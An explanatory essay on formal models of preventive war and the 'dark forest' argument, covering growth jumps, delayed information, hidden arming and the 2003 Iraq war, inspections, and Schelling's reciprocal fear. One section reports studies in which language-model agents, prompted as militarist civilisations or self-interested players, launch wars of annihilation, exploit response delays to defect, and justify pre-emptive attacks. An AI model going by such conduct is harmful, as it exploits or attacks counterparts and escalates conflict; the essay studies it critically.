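The dark forest argument depends less on steady growth than on the possibility of a technological explosion. changkun models this by multiplying a civilisation's capability by a steady growth factor and a random one. If the random factor can be arbitrarily large, a civilisation at any level has some chance of becoming able to destroy its neighbours before they can check on it. With an upper limit on that factor, a civilisation that starts far enough behind cannot reach the lethal level in that time, however erratic its growth.

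Even when a jump is possible, its probability has a limit. Let V be the variance of the random term in logarithms, and let d be the distance, also in logarithms, between the lethal level and the level the rival is expected to reach. If the random term averages zero, changkun shows that the chance of reaching the lethal level is at most

V/d².

If the lethal level is four times the expected one, d is 1.39. With a standard deviation of 0.3, V is 0.09 and the chance is at most 4.7%.

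This bound holds for any distribution, so the true chance may be far lower. Suppose a rival has a 4% chance of ending up five times as strong as it otherwise would. The standard deviation is then about 0.32, the bound is 5.2% and the true chance of reaching the lethal level is 4%. If the random term were normally distributed with the same variance, the chance would be only about five in a million. A leader that estimates the variance from ordinary years and assumes a normal distribution could therefore miss nearly all of the danger from rare jumps. Its estimate of the variance could also be too low if no jumps happened while it was watching.

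The bound gets weaker over longer periods because shocks accumulate. If each year adds 0.09 to the variance and the rival's expected level stays the same, the bound rises from 4.7% after one year to 23% after five. After about 21 years it passes 100% and no longer rules anything out. If the rival's capability were expected to rise, d would be smaller and the bound would reach 100% sooner.

In changkun's simulation of civilisations that reason about whether to strike, those that were not inherently hostile struck first at a median of 18% of the civilisations they found. Adding occasional fivefold jumps in growth doubled this to 36%. Nobody struck first when there was no growth and all civilisations were equally capable. This doesn't isolate the effect of growth, because removing growth also removed the differences in strength, and civilisations struck only 1% of their peers even when there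 was growth. The high strike rate also depends on the very low cost of a strike in the simulation. When changkun made strikes a hundred times as costly, the median fell from 36% to 1%.

One objection is that technological growth may be smooth or limited. If it is smooth, V is small and the chance of a lethal jump is close to zero. Physical limits on energy, speed and computation may also cap what any civilisation can do. changkun accepts that human history contains no instantaneous jump across orders of magnitude, but replies that one civilisation is too small a sample to rule such jumps out. changkun also notes that the model rests on a separate assumption, that every civilisation that becomes able to destroy others is willing to do it. The objection has more force for rivals on Earth, whose growth others can study. Monteiro observes that most large, fast shifts in power come from military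 investment, which suggests that a government should look for the programme that would produce a jump instead of relying only on past growth rates.

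## Acting on old information

In the examples so far, the leader knows its rival's current strength and is unsure only about the future. A real leader often has to rely on information that is months or years old, and its strike will take additional time to arrive. By then the rival may be much stronger than it looked.

### Three delays

The *information delay* is the time between a change in the rival and when the leader learns of it. The *travel time* is the time from the launch of a strike to its impact, and the *reply time* is the time from impact until the victim's retaliation reaches the attacker. Between stars, each is at least as long as light takes to make the trip. On Earth, the three can differ greatly. A government might discover a weapons programme three years after it began, bomb it within a day and face retaliation an hour later.

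Suppose the leader sees the rival at a capability ratio of R, and let T be the information delay plus the travel time. On impact the ratio will be R multiplied by e^(−μT), so the target will still be the weaker side only if

T < ln(R)/μ.

This is the overtaking time from the last section, but the clock starts at the moment the picture shows, not when the leader looks at it. With R = 4 and μ = 0.4, the limit is 3.5 years. For the same growth gap:

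| Information delay plus travel time | R on impact if the leader saw 4 | R the leader must see to be twice as strong on impact |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 year | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| 2 years | 1.8 | 4.5 |
| 3 years | 1.2 | 6.6 |
| 4 years | 0.8 | 9.9 |
| 6 years | 0.4 | 22 |

The limit is shorter if the leader is growing too. A leader that compares its current strength with old information about the rival counts its own recent growth but misses the rival's. The missiles or ships it sends also don't improve on the way, while the rival keeps growing. The limit therefore depends on the rival's full growth rate, not just on how much faster the rival is growing than the leader.

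In *MAD with aliens?*, Korhonen (2013) estimates these delays for attacks between stars. If a million civilisations were spread evenly through the galaxy, they would be about 200 light years apart on average, and the information delay and travel time would total at least 400 years. With a hundred thousand civilisations, the minimum would be almost 900 years. A fourfold lead lasts 400 years only if the target gains less than about 0.35% a year on the attacker. Even a thousandfold lead disappears in that time if the target gains about 1.7% a year.

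Old information does more harm to a first strike than to retaliation. An attacker trying to disarm its victim has to find every base and settlement, including any built after the light it sees was emitted. Korhonen notes that a victim that only wants to do damage in return can use a much older map. The victim also has no need to hurry, because time spent preparing a response matters much less when a strike takes decades to arrive. Nuclear powers on Earth, by contrast, keep forces ready to launch within minutes and accept some risk of accidents.

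The leader may misread even up-to-date information. Korhonen imagines a sixteenth-century captain who sees pleasure boats off a modern resort and concludes from their sails that the locals are no match for a war galleon. Old technologies stay in use long after better ones exist, so visible activity can be a poor guide to capability even when no one is trying to conceal it.

### Too early or too late

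A leader that knows its information is old has a reason to strike earlier. If the total delay is two years and it wants to be at least twice as strong as its rival when the strike lands, it has to launch while the ratio it sees is still about 4.5, before that ratio looks alarming.

In changkun's model, delay also raises the base threat, π, which is the probability that the other side will strike whatever one does oneself. Let h be the chance that the rival is hostile now, and γ the chance that a rival which is not hostile now becomes a lethal threat before the leader can check on it. Then

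π = 1 − (1 − h)(1 − γ).

If h is 10% and a harmless rival has a 2% chance each year of becoming a threat, π is about 12% when checking takes one year and 40% when it takes twenty. The 40% figure is probably too high, because the model assumes that every rival able to attack is also willing to.

But the longer the delay, the less the leader knows about how strong the rival will be when the strike lands. Take the rival from the last section, whose growth gap is either 0.05 or 0.4. If the leader sees R = 4 and the total delay is five years, the ratio on impact will be 3.1 if the rival is slow, which leaves it still far behind, or 0.54 if it is fast, which makes it almost twice as strong as the attacker. Striking earlier makes the leader less likely to hit a stronger rival but more likely to attack one that was still far behind, because it has seen less of the rival's growth when it decides.

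### Slow answers and old pictures

The waiting example from the last section can show which effect is stronger. There striking at once was better only if K, the cost of a strike, was below about 0.07S, with S the value of stopping a fast rival. Now suppose that the leader learns whether the rival is fast or slow after three years instead of one, perhaps because it has no earlier chance to inspect. If the rival is fast, R will have fallen to 1.2 by then and the leader's chance of success to 0.546. Waiting is worth

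0.5 × (0.546S − K),

while striking now is still worth 0.4S − K. Striking at once is now better whenever K is below about 0.25S. With S = 100 and K = 20, waiting is worth 17.3 instead of 26.4, which is less than the 20 from an immediate strike, so the longer delay alone reverses the decision.

Old information affects the choice to strike much less than a long wait to learn whether the rival is fast. Suppose one more year of watching is again enough to tell a fast rival from a slow one, but everything the leader sees is two years old. The leader sees R = 4, but a fast rival has already brought the ratio down to 1.8, so striking now is worth only 0.32S − K. After another year of watching, the ratio is 1.2, and waiting is worth the same as in the three-year case. Striking at once is better only if K is below about 0.10S, which is not much higher than the threshold with current information. A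 strike that takes two years to arrive gives the same result.

Delay therefore favours striking early mainly when it falls between the leader's decision and the moment the leader learns the truth. Delay that has already passed, or that any strike will face in transit, makes striking less attractive both now and later, and a long enough delay of this kind removes the case for striking altogether. In this example, an immediate strike is worth 0.4S − K without delay, but 0.13S − K with a total delay of six years.

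### Punishment that comes late

Delay also weakens peace between parties that deal with each other repeatedly. Each can deter the other by threatening to answer any strike with strikes in every later round. If retaliation comes late, the attacker enjoys its gains for longer and gives less weight to the punishment.

changkun derives a limit on the delay from three payoffs per round. Each side gets w if both hold back. A side that strikes while the other holds back gets g, and each side gets p if both strike. (This p is a payoff, not a chance of winning.) Striking a peaceful neighbour is tempting and a war of mutual strikes is worse than peace, so p < w < g. A side that holds back while the other strikes gets no more than p.

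With a discount factor of δ per round, holding back forever is worth w/(1 − δ). A side that strikes gets g once and p from then on, which is worth g + δp/(1 − δ). Multiplying both by (1 − δ) shows that holding back is at least as good if

w ≥ (1 − δ)g + δp, or δ ≥ (g − w)/(g − p).

Now let each round last as long as the round-trip delay τ, the travel time plus the reply time. If r is the yearly discount rate, then δ = e^(−rτ), and the condition becomes

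rτ ≤ ln((g − p)/(g − w)).

With g = 5, w = 3 and p = 1, the right side is ln 2, or 0.69. At a discount rate of 5% a year, the threat can keep the peace as long as the round trip takes no more than about 13.9 years. A bigger temptation shortens the limit, to 5 years if g is 10.

Only the product of the discount rate and the delay matters, so very patient parties can tolerate very long delays. At a discount rate of 1% a year, the longest tolerable delay is 69 years. Civilisations 200 light years apart, with a 400-year round trip, would need a rate below about 0.17%. Patience helps to keep the peace in this model because nobody is declining, whereas in the preventive-war models it made a declining leader readier to fight. At a 5% rate, if growth raises the challenger's payoff from mutual striking from 1 to 2 and its other payoffs stay the same, the longest delay it can tolerate falls from 13.9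 years to 8.1. A threat that once restrained it may therefore stop working as it grows.

The condition makes peace possible but does not guarantee it, because mutual striking is also an equilibrium. It assumes that the victim survives to punish the attacker, so it fits repeated lesser attacks, such as sabotage or border raids, better than a single strike that might permanently disable the victim. Third parties may also punish an attacker, though Dam points out that their responses can be delayed too.

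Experiments with people support the basic mechanism. In *A Continuous Dilemma*, Friedman and Oprea (2012) had pairs of students play 60-second matches of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. When players could respond to each other's moves almost instantly, the median rate of mutual cooperation was about 90% in most versions of the game. When they could act only eight times a minute, cooperation was less than half as common, and when they chose only once per match, it almost vanished. In further sessions, the rate fell almost linearly as the time between moves grew.

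Standard theory predicts no cooperation at any speed in a game with a known end, so these results support the idea that quick replies deter defection but do not confirm changkun's formula. Slower rounds delayed the players' own moves as well as their information.

In *Cooperative Institutions*, Evdokimov and Rahman (2014) delayed only the information, in a setting where theory says delay should help. Players saw a signal instead of each other's choices. In each period, it rose with probability 3/4 if both cooperated and 1/2 otherwise. A player who punishes every bad signal will therefore often punish a cooperative partner, but one who receives many signals at once can judge them together and make fewer mistakes. In theory, the pair could earn at most 20 points per period if they saw each signal as it came, but more than 29 out of a possible 30 if the signals came in blocks of a hundred. In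 the experiment, however, subjects earned significantly more without the delay. Letting them send each other limited messages about their strategies raised earnings.

Players can sometimes sustain cooperation even when information arrives late. The folk theorem shows that sufficiently patient players can cooperate in a repeated game, and *Delayed-Response Strategies in Repeated Games with Observation Lags* (Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers, 2011) extends this result to information that arrives after random lags. The players wait before they respond, so that late news has time to arrive. This still requires patience, and a leader that expects its rival to overtake it may feel unable to wait.

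### Language models playing with delay

*What if LLMs Have Different World Views* (Xue, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tested delayed information in a simulation called CosmoAgent. Language models, either GPT-4 or GPT-3.5, ran civilisations with a pacifist, militarist or isolationist outlook. In each round, a model divided growth among five resources, including military strength and technology, and could offer friendship, cooperate, mobilise or launch a war of annihilation. A civilisation needed at least twice its target's military strength to win such a war. Civilisations in one group learned about each other immediately, while in the other group news took a number of rounds that depended on distance.

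When information arrived without delay, militarist civilisations declared war as soon as they met another civilisation. When it arrived late, they still attacked less developed civilisations directly, but mobilised first against equals or superiors. Xue and colleagues point out that a target that arms or finds allies during this pause can narrow the gap, while one that carries on peacefully falls further behind. Delay changed 62% of public actions for GPT-4's militarists, 49% for its isolationists and 21% for its pacifists. For GPT-3.5, the figures were 37%, 18% and 9%.

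These results are weak evidence about how delay affects a decision to strike. The militarist prompt described a dark forest and included the words "we must strike first, or we will be eliminated", so the aggression came from the instructions. The prompt also included a warning that a target might have grown since the last report, which may explain some of the caution. Language models can give different answers to the same prompt, so some decisions might have changed without any delay. Xue and colleagues print one decision in which a civilisation launches a war of annihilation just after noting that its own military strength has fallen to zero. Both models are now far out of date, and Xue and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has data on real alien civilisations with which to check the simulation.

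*Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays* (Nishimoto, Asatani and Sakata, 2026) later tested newer models in a simpler game. Pairs of agents, run by GPT-5-mini or Claude Sonnet 4, played a 60-second prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs of 5, 3 and 1 as in the example above. Each agent's moves took between 0 and 20 seconds to reach the other. The instructions told the agents about the delay and asked them only to maximise their own reward.

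Mutual cooperation fell sharply at delays of 5 and 10 seconds, as agents began to exploit the time before the other could respond. One agent took its opponent's failure to retaliate as a sign of patience and defected again. At 15 and 20 seconds, cooperation partly recovered. Nishimoto and colleagues explain that the temptation to defect was even greater at these delays, but long chains of defection and revenge had less chance to develop. A simple model produced the same pattern by combining tit-for-tat with a tendency to defect that rose with the delay.

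The partial recovery may not carry over to longer contests. Each delay had only ten trials, and a 60-second game with a 20-second delay leaves time for only two or three successive acts of retaliation. The agents were also told to be highly agreeable, and they often returned to cooperation soon after defecting. None of them could destroy its opponent, so they risked only a few points by waiting.

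*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) examines the decision to strike first more directly. In its game, any attack ends the interaction, and some agents justified attacking as a precaution. Peace lasted half a period on average with three agents, and 1.7 periods when the agents knew when the game would end. Letting agents send public messages made mutual first strikes less common. The experiment varied the number of agents, the time horizon and communication, but not the age of the agents' information.

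## Growth that is hidden until it is finished

The models so far mostly treat the challenger's growth as something that just happens. But a challenger decides whether to start a secret weapons programme, and the leader may find out only when the weapons exist. Debs and Monteiro (2013) model this decision in *Known Unknowns* and use the model to explain the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003, a preventive strike on a state that turned out not to be arming.

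### The order of moves

The game has two periods, and in each of them the two sides divide a prize.

1. The challenger secretly decides whether to invest in a build-up, which costs it k.
2. The leader receives a signal. If the challenger is arming, the signal reveals it with probability v. If the challenger is not arming, the signal shows nothing. The leader can therefore miss a real build-up but never sees evidence of a false one.
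3. The leader either attacks, which always stops a build-up, or offers the challenger a share of the prize.
4. In the second period, a challenger that invested and escaped attack has its new weapons, and the two sides bargain again.

Suppose the prize is worth 100 in each period and a war costs each side 10. With a capability ratio of R = 4, the challenger has a 20% chance of winning, so it expects 10 from a war. The leader makes the offers, and it gives the challenger exactly 10 and keeps 90. The new weapons would reduce R to 1/4. The challenger would then win 80% of the time, and the leader would have to offer it 70. Let δ = 0.9 and k = 9.

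Most of the results depend on k, E and L. The effect of the build-up, E, is the amount it would transfer from the leader to the challenger, 0.9 × (70 − 10) = 54. The loss from a strike, L, is the amount the leader gives up by fighting in the first period instead of bargaining. The leader expects 70 from a war and 90 from a bargain, so L = 20.

### Why full transparency gives peace

If v = 1, the leader sees every build-up and would respond by attacking, because an attack would cost it 20 and save it 54. The challenger knows this, so it does not spend 9 on weapons it would never get to use, and the leader has no need to attack.

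Smaller build-ups don't lead to war either. If the weapons raised the challenger's chance of winning to only 40%, E would be 18. The challenger would arm openly and the leader would allow it, because the leader would lose more by striking than by letting the build-up go ahead. If E were less than k, the challenger would not arm.

So with perfect information there is peace, however large the possible shift in power. But when nobody chooses the growth, a large enough shift makes war unavoidable, because a threat can't stop an economy from growing by itself the way it can stop a challenger from building weapons.

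### Why poor detection makes both sides randomise

Now suppose that the leader sees nothing at all. The political scientist William Spaniel points out that the two sides are then in effect choosing at the same time. In the example, their total payoffs are:

| | Leader attacks | Leader does not attack |
|---|---|---|
| Challenger arms | Challenger 10, leader 151 | Challenger 64, leader 117 |
| Challenger does not arm | Challenger 19, leader 151 | Challenger 19, leader 171 |

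No cell of this table is an equilibrium. If the leader is sure to attack, the challenger should not arm. But then the leader has no reason to attack, and if it won't attack, the challenger should arm, which gives the leader a reason to attack. In the only equilibrium, each side is unpredictable.

The same thing happens with partial detection, as long as v is below 1 − k/E. The challenger arms with probability

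x = 1 / (v + (1 − v)E/L),

and the leader, when its signal shows nothing, attacks anyway with probability

y = 1 − k / ((1 − v)E).

Each side acts with a probability that leaves the other indifferent between its two options. The challenger arms just often enough that, after an empty signal, the leader still sees a probability of L/E that the challenger is arming. At that probability, 37% in the example, the leader's expected gain from a strike equals its expected loss. The leader attacks just often enough to offset the challenger's expected gain from arming.

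With v = 0.5, the challenger arms 54% of the time, and the leader attacks 67% of the time when it has no evidence of arming. War breaks out in 76% of cases, and 40% of the wars are against a challenger that was not arming. Debs and Monteiro call these wars "mistaken", although attacking was reasonable given what the leader knew.

### What better detection does

| Detection, v | Challenger arms | Leader attacks without evidence | War | Share of wars that are mistaken |
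|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 37% | 83% | 83% | 63% |
| 50% | 54% | 67% | 76% | 40% |
| 75% | 70% | 33% | 68% | 15% |
| 80% | 75% | 17% | 66% | 6% |
| 85% | 0% | 0% | 0% | none |

Better detection makes war rarer and mistaken wars much rarer, as Debs and Monteiro prove in general. But until v reaches 83%, the main improvement is that fewer wars are mistaken. War is still more likely than not when v is 80%, and it disappears at 83%. A government that improves its intelligence from poor to fairly good may therefore see little change in how often it faces war.

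The challenger also arms more often as detection improves, up to the threshold. When a good detector finds nothing, the leader is reassured and attacks less often without evidence. This makes arming more tempting for the challenger.

Bas and Coe (2016), in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, reach a similar conclusion from a model in which a nuclear programme advances by chance and the leader observes its progress imperfectly. The leader waits to attack until the programme seems nearly complete, and better monitoring may encourage a state to start a programme. Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives* reports that, in Bas and Coe's data on 219 cases, preventive attacks were associated with estimates that a state was close to a bomb.

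In Debs and Monteiro's model, hiding its work helps a challenger only if the leader overestimates its own ability to detect that work. If the leader knows how bad its detection is, it strikes more often without evidence when the challenger hides better. An arming challenger therefore escapes both detection and attack with the same probability, k/E (one in six here), at every level of v below the threshold.

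### More effective strikes, more mistaken wars

In a longer version of the model, the game goes on indefinitely, new weapons last forever, and a strike stops the challenger from arming for N periods. Permanent weapons are much more tempting to the challenger. With the same numbers as before, the leader has to detect 98.3% of build-ups to deter them, compared with 83% in the two-period game.

When a strike works for longer, the leader gains more from it, so it is willing to attack on a weaker suspicion. The challenger responds by arming less often. The leader still attacks without evidence as often as before, because that rate depends on what the challenger stands to gain from arming, which has not changed. Where war was already possible, it becomes slightly rarer, but a larger share of strikes hit challengers that were not arming. War also becomes possible in some situations where a less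 effective strike would not have been worth launching.

Reducing L, the leader's loss from a strike, has the same effect, which is easier to see in the two-period game. If L falls from 20 to 10 and v stays at 0.5, the challenger arms 31% of the time instead of 54%. The chance of war falls only from 76% to 72%, and the share of wars that are mistaken rises from 40% to 64%. A leader with excellent weapons and mediocre intelligence should therefore expect many of its preventive strikes to hit states that its strength had already deterred from arming.

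The direction of the effects is more believable than their size. The exact probabilities are not forecasts, because no real government behaves as they imply. In the longer version with v = 0.5, the leader attacks without evidence in 97% of the periods in which the challenger could arm. If a strike works for ten periods, the challenger arms only about 1% of the time, so almost every war is mistaken.

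In the longer version, the leader can also keep the peace by offering the challenger more than the minimum for as long as it shows no sign of arming. This can work if the leader loses less from the necessary concessions than from a strike, with the loss from the strike spread over the time that it works. Effective strikes make this approach less attractive. Patience may not help either, because a patient challenger cares more about the lasting benefits of weapons and has to be offered more to give them up.

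### The Iraq war of 2003

*What Caused the Iraq War?* (Debs and Monteiro, 2013) argues that the invasion fits this logic. American officials thought that nuclear weapons would make Saddam Hussein's regime immune to attack, so E was large. They expected an easy victory like that of 1991, so L was small. The attacks of September 11, 2001 made them trust their intelligence agencies less and fear the consequences of an Iraqi bomb more. In September 2002 Saddam agreed to readmit United Nations inspectors, who had been absent for nearly four years, but their findings were ambiguous.

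Unlike Iraq, North Korea had a nuclear weapons programme. But its conventional forces could have done enormous damage to America's allies in a war, and Debs and Monteiro argue that a bomb would have changed less there because the United States already had few options. The United States attacked Iraq, which could do less damage in a war. Coe and Vaynman (2019) report in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that Iraq had suspended its weapons of mass destruction programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended.

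The political scientist David Lake doubts that the two governments were this rational, and argues in *Two Cheers for Bargaining Theory* (2010) that both deluded themselves. In a later exchange, Lake added that American officials were convinced Iraq was arming, so the uncertainty the model requires was absent. Debs and Monteiro reply that officials were not certain Iraq was arming, but could not rule it out or be sure of catching a future attempt in time.

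The model can explain an attack made without direct evidence, since a leader needs only enough suspicion to attack. Coe and Vaynman describe American intelligence on Iraq as resting almost entirely on presumption. Iraq had previously hidden its programmes so well that a lack of direct evidence proved little, much as it proves little when a poor detector finds nothing. But the model has no false alarms, so it can't represent a government that misreads or exaggerates the evidence it has.

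The size of the stakes is harder to defend. Debs and Monteiro link the war to the "one percent doctrine" attributed to Vice President Dick Cheney, under which the United States should treat unlikely but catastrophic threats as certain. In their model, attacking on a 1% suspicion makes sense only if the shift in power would harm the leader a hundred times as much as the war would. Lake objects that bargaining theory ignores the cost of governing a country after defeating it, and a critic in Washington Monthly likewise doubts that the theory explains the long occupation. The model shows what a leader should do given estimates of E and L, but it does not explain why this leader's estimate of L was so low.

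Spaniel's objection concerns the last weeks before the invasion. By mid-February 2003, 100,000 American troops were in Kuwait and Saddam had begun to cooperate. Hans Blix, who led the inspections, later recalled that Iraqi officials had become "almost frantic in submitting material". Spaniel argues that if the problem had been a lack of information, the United States would have used this opening to negotiate.

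Debs and Monteiro answer that Blix's reports were still ambiguous, and that fear of missing a future programme might have been enough to cause war even if Washington had known that Iraq had none in March 2003. The second point is consistent with their longer model, but it makes the explanation hard to test, because almost no evidence from Iraq could have ruled out a future programme.

The model may also be based on the wrong motive. According to *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (2023), scholars are still divided between a "security school", which emphasises weapons and terrorism, and a "hegemony school", which holds that the United States fought to preserve and extend its dominance. If the hegemony school is right, better detection would not have prevented the war. The model is most useful for explaining why a government that feared a hidden programme would attack Iraq and leave North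 Korea alone.

### Would inspections solve the problem?

If hidden growth causes war, inspections seem the obvious remedy. Debs and Monteiro doubt that inspectors could have proved that Iraq had no programme. Coe and Vaynman disagree, pointing out that inspectors could have been stationed throughout Iraq for far less than the war cost. After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group searched for the weapons and established that there were none, even during an insurgency.

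In their own model, the two sides can always agree on some level of monitoring, however tempting it would be to cheat, if monitoring reveals only whether the challenger is arming. But inspectors also learn where the bases are, how well defended they are and who guards the ruler. Monitoring has to reveal enough to deter cheating without giving the leader so much military advantage that it would rather use the information than keep the deal. Sometimes no level of monitoring meets both conditions. The leader then has a commitment problem of its own, because it can't promise not to exploit what it learns.

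In the running example, a challenger might refuse inspections because it gains nothing from them. It gets 19 over the two periods whether or not the leader can detect a build-up, because the leader makes the offers and keeps the whole benefit of peace. If inspections also raised the leader's chance of winning a war from 80% to 85%, the challenger's total would fall to 9.5. Even a challenger with nothing to hide would then keep inspectors out unless the leader paid for access and the challenger trusted it to keep paying.

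Iraq had good reason to worry about this. The United States was trying to bring about Saddam's overthrow, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Inspectors needed access to Saddam's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work but were also his homes. They also needed access to the Special Security Office, which both hid the weapons programmes and protected Saddam. Coe and Vaynman report that nearly all the obstructed visits involved such places. American officials mostly took the obstruction as a sign of guilt.

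Iraq's past concealment also made honesty less rewarding. Braut-Hegghammer (2020), in *Cheater's Dilemma*, explains that further revelations made an end to sanctions unlikely, but continued denial also kept them in place. Iraq's leaders also had trouble controlling the officials meant to carry out their policy. The model omits this problem because it treats each state as a single decision-maker.

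Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the danger to the regime, Iraq would have accepted full inspections and there would have been no war. This conclusion is too strong if Spaniel is right that Washington ignored Iraq's late cooperation. Arms control in other periods supports their argument better. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which took years to build and were easy for spies to see. They reached no such agreement on aircraft or armies. Limits on those would have required inspections, and the British feared that inspectors would expose how low Britain's military stocks had fallen.

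The severity of the problem can also change. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections to enforce a ban on intermediate-range missiles. The Soviet Union refused, and the Americans later realised that they could not accept such inspections either. The treaty that followed relied on narrower inspections, including a sensor at one factory that could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of permitted ones. Satellites had earlier let states monitor some limits without entering the other side's territory. A neutral inspector could in principle report only whether a state was complying, but the CIA's infiltration of inspection teams in Iraq shows why a state might not trust one.

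Uncertainty from leadership changes or social unrest can also make arms control possible between adversaries, according to *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*, New Books Network's summary of Vaynman's 2026 book.

Inspections can help even if they miss a great deal. Spaniel argues that they close off the cheapest places to build weapons, which raises k, the cost of arming, and so reduces the payment needed to keep the challenger from arming. In the example, arming would bring the challenger a net gain of 54 − 9 = 45 if nobody attacked, so the leader would have to pay it that much not to arm. The leader prefers to strike, which costs only 20. If inspections raised k to 35, a payment of 19 would be enough, and the leader would rather pay. The challenger would end up with 38 instead of 19, which gives it a reason to let the inspectors in, provided the leader can be trusted to pay and the inspectors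 do not reveal too much else.

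## When each side fears the other's fear

So far, the leader has worried mainly about what the challenger is building. But each side may also strike because it expects the other to. This fear is behind Liu's chain of suspicion, and it could apparently drive two sides into war even if both would prefer peace.

### Schelling's burglar

In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1958) asked whether a small chance of attack can grow through a "multiplier" effect, as each side considers what the other fears. His book chapter (Schelling 1980) describes a householder and an armed burglar who meet downstairs at night. Neither wants to shoot, but either might if he thought the other was about to.

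Schelling's model starts from a single known risk for each side, the chance that it will attack irrationally or by accident even when it has decided not to. He rejects combining the chance that the burglar wants to shoot with the chance that he thinks the householder does, the chance that he thinks the householder thinks he does, and so on. Each number would be a separate guess, and nothing in the situation determines the next one.

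If neither side attacks, each gets 1. A side that attacks alone gets 0.5 and its victim gets −0.5, and if both attack, both get 0. Suppose that each side has a 20% chance of attacking against its better judgement. If the other side has chosen restraint, choosing restraint is worth 0.64, allowing for a side's own chance of attacking anyway, and choosing to attack is worth 0.4. Both therefore choose restraint, and the risk from each side stays at 20%. If the chance is 80% instead, attacking is worth 0.1 and restraint only 0.04, so both attack. Both sides choose to attack once the chance exceeds 50%, even if it does so on only one side. If the risk is 80% on one side and 20% on the other, the safer side attacks in self-defence, and the more dangerous side foresees this and attacks too.

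The probability of attack either stays at its original level or jumps to certainty, so there is no multiplier here. If the known risk is too low to make either side shoot, each can see that the other has no reason to shoot out of fear, and the higher levels of suspicion have no basis.

Schelling finds the gradual build-up only when fear changes the probability of an attack without anyone deciding to attack. A nervous householder may become more likely to shoot as he gets more frightened, and the burglar, seeing this, becomes more nervous himself. A government that decides by vote can behave the same way if its members differ in how much danger they tolerate and chance affects who turns up.

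Warning systems can also feed this mutual fear, even when calm people are in charge. Such a system may mistake an attacking plane for a seagull, or the reverse, and on a fixed budget, reducing one error increases the other. When the danger of attack rises, each government sets its system to react to weaker evidence. This makes it more likely to attack by mistake, which increases the danger to the other. The danger may level off or keep growing. Even if it levels off, both governments face a higher risk than if they had agreed to make their systems less sensitive.

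### When moving first is an advantage

Schelling's example assumes that fear of an attack makes attacking more attractive. Baliga and Sjöström (2017), in *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, examine when this is true. In their game, two sides each hold half of a territory. Either can challenge the other, for instance by sending troops across the line. If only one does, the other must give up some land or fight a war in which the challenger may have the advantage of moving first. If both do, they fight with even odds. Neither knows how burdensome the other finds it to issue a challenge.

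Economists call two sides' challenges *strategic complements* if each side is more inclined to challenge when it expects the other to do so. Fear can then escalate, because a side that fears a challenge becomes more likely to make one, which gives the other side more reason to fear. If expecting a challenge instead makes a side less inclined to challenge, the actions are *strategic substitutes*. The standard example is the game of Chicken, in which a driver who expects the other car to keep going would rather swerve.

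Baliga and Sjöström find that if the losses from war are small and the advantage of moving first is large, the two sides' challenges are complements, meaning that each side gains more from challenging when the other does too. Suppose a side values a share x of the territory at √x, so the whole is worth 1 and half is worth 0.71, and suppose war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. If the side that moves first wins 90% of wars, a challenge gains 0.40 against an opponent that is also challenging and 0.29 against one that is not, before subtracting the loss from issuing the challenge. If the first mover wins only 60%, the gains are 0.10 and 0.25. The challenges become complements when the first mover wins about 79% of the time.

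A larger first-move advantage increases both the loss from being caught unprepared and the gain from catching the other side. The loss matters more because each extra piece of land is worth less than the last. If the cost of war is above about 0.21 in this example, no first-move advantage is large enough to make each side's fear increase the other's, because both sides mainly want to avoid fighting.

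As the losses from war rise, conflict at first becomes more likely, because the victim of a surprise challenge will give up more land to avoid fighting, which makes challenges more profitable. Further increases make conflict rarer only once the victim would already give up everything.

Baliga and Sjöström also consider a rising power that has caught up in military strength but still holds less of the territory. As its share grows, it becomes less aggressive because it has more to lose. The established power may become more aggressive, and in some cases this raises the overall risk of conflict. The effect can be small. In a version of the model where war costs 30% of the territory's value and moving first is a large advantage, the probability of conflict rises from about 13.6% to 14.8% as the established power's share falls from 83% to 50%. Military strength is equal throughout, so the result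 does not apply to a challenger whose growth changes the odds of winning a war.

### The threshold for striking

changkun models two civilisations that have found each other and must each decide whether to strike or wait. Either side's strike succeeds with probability q. Being destroyed costs M, and launching a strike costs K. If a strike fails, the target strikes back, also with probability q of success. changkun checked the theorems with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs step by step. The results therefore follow from the assumptions, but Lean cannot show that the assumptions are true of any real rivals.

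Let b be the probability that one side assigns to being struck by the other. If it waits, it is destroyed with probability bq, so its expected loss is bqM. If it strikes, it is destroyed only if its own strike fails and the reply succeeds, so its expected loss is (1 − q)qM + K. Striking is better if

bqM > (1 − q)qM + K.

Dividing by qM gives

b > 1 − q + K/(qM).

If q = 0.7 and strikes cost nothing, a civilisation should strike once it thinks the chance of being struck is above 30%. With M = 100, a strike that costs 7 raises this threshold to 40%. A strike that costs 49 or more is not justified even if the civilisation is certain it will be struck.

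Making M larger lowers the threshold, but never below 1 − q. A failed strike can lead to extinction, as waiting can, so higher stakes make both choices more dangerous. Even a civilisation facing extinction should strike on slight suspicion only if strikes take few resources and almost never fail.

Suppose K is small enough to ignore. If each side is sure the other will strike, both strike, and this is an equilibrium. If each expects a peaceful rival to wait, the chance of being struck is only the base threat, π, which comes from rivals that would strike in any case. Restraint is then also an equilibrium if π is at most 1 − q.

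Both sides are better off with restraint, but it may be the riskier choice. Suppose a side thinks that a peaceful rival is equally likely to strike or wait. It then puts its chance of being struck at π + (1 − π)/2. This is above the threshold of 1 − q if

q > (1 − π)/2,

and striking is then risk-dominant. With q = 0.7 and π = 0.1, the chance of being struck is 55%, well above the threshold of 30%. Restraint is possible in this case, but only while each side believes that a peaceful rival has less than about a 22% chance of striking out of fear.

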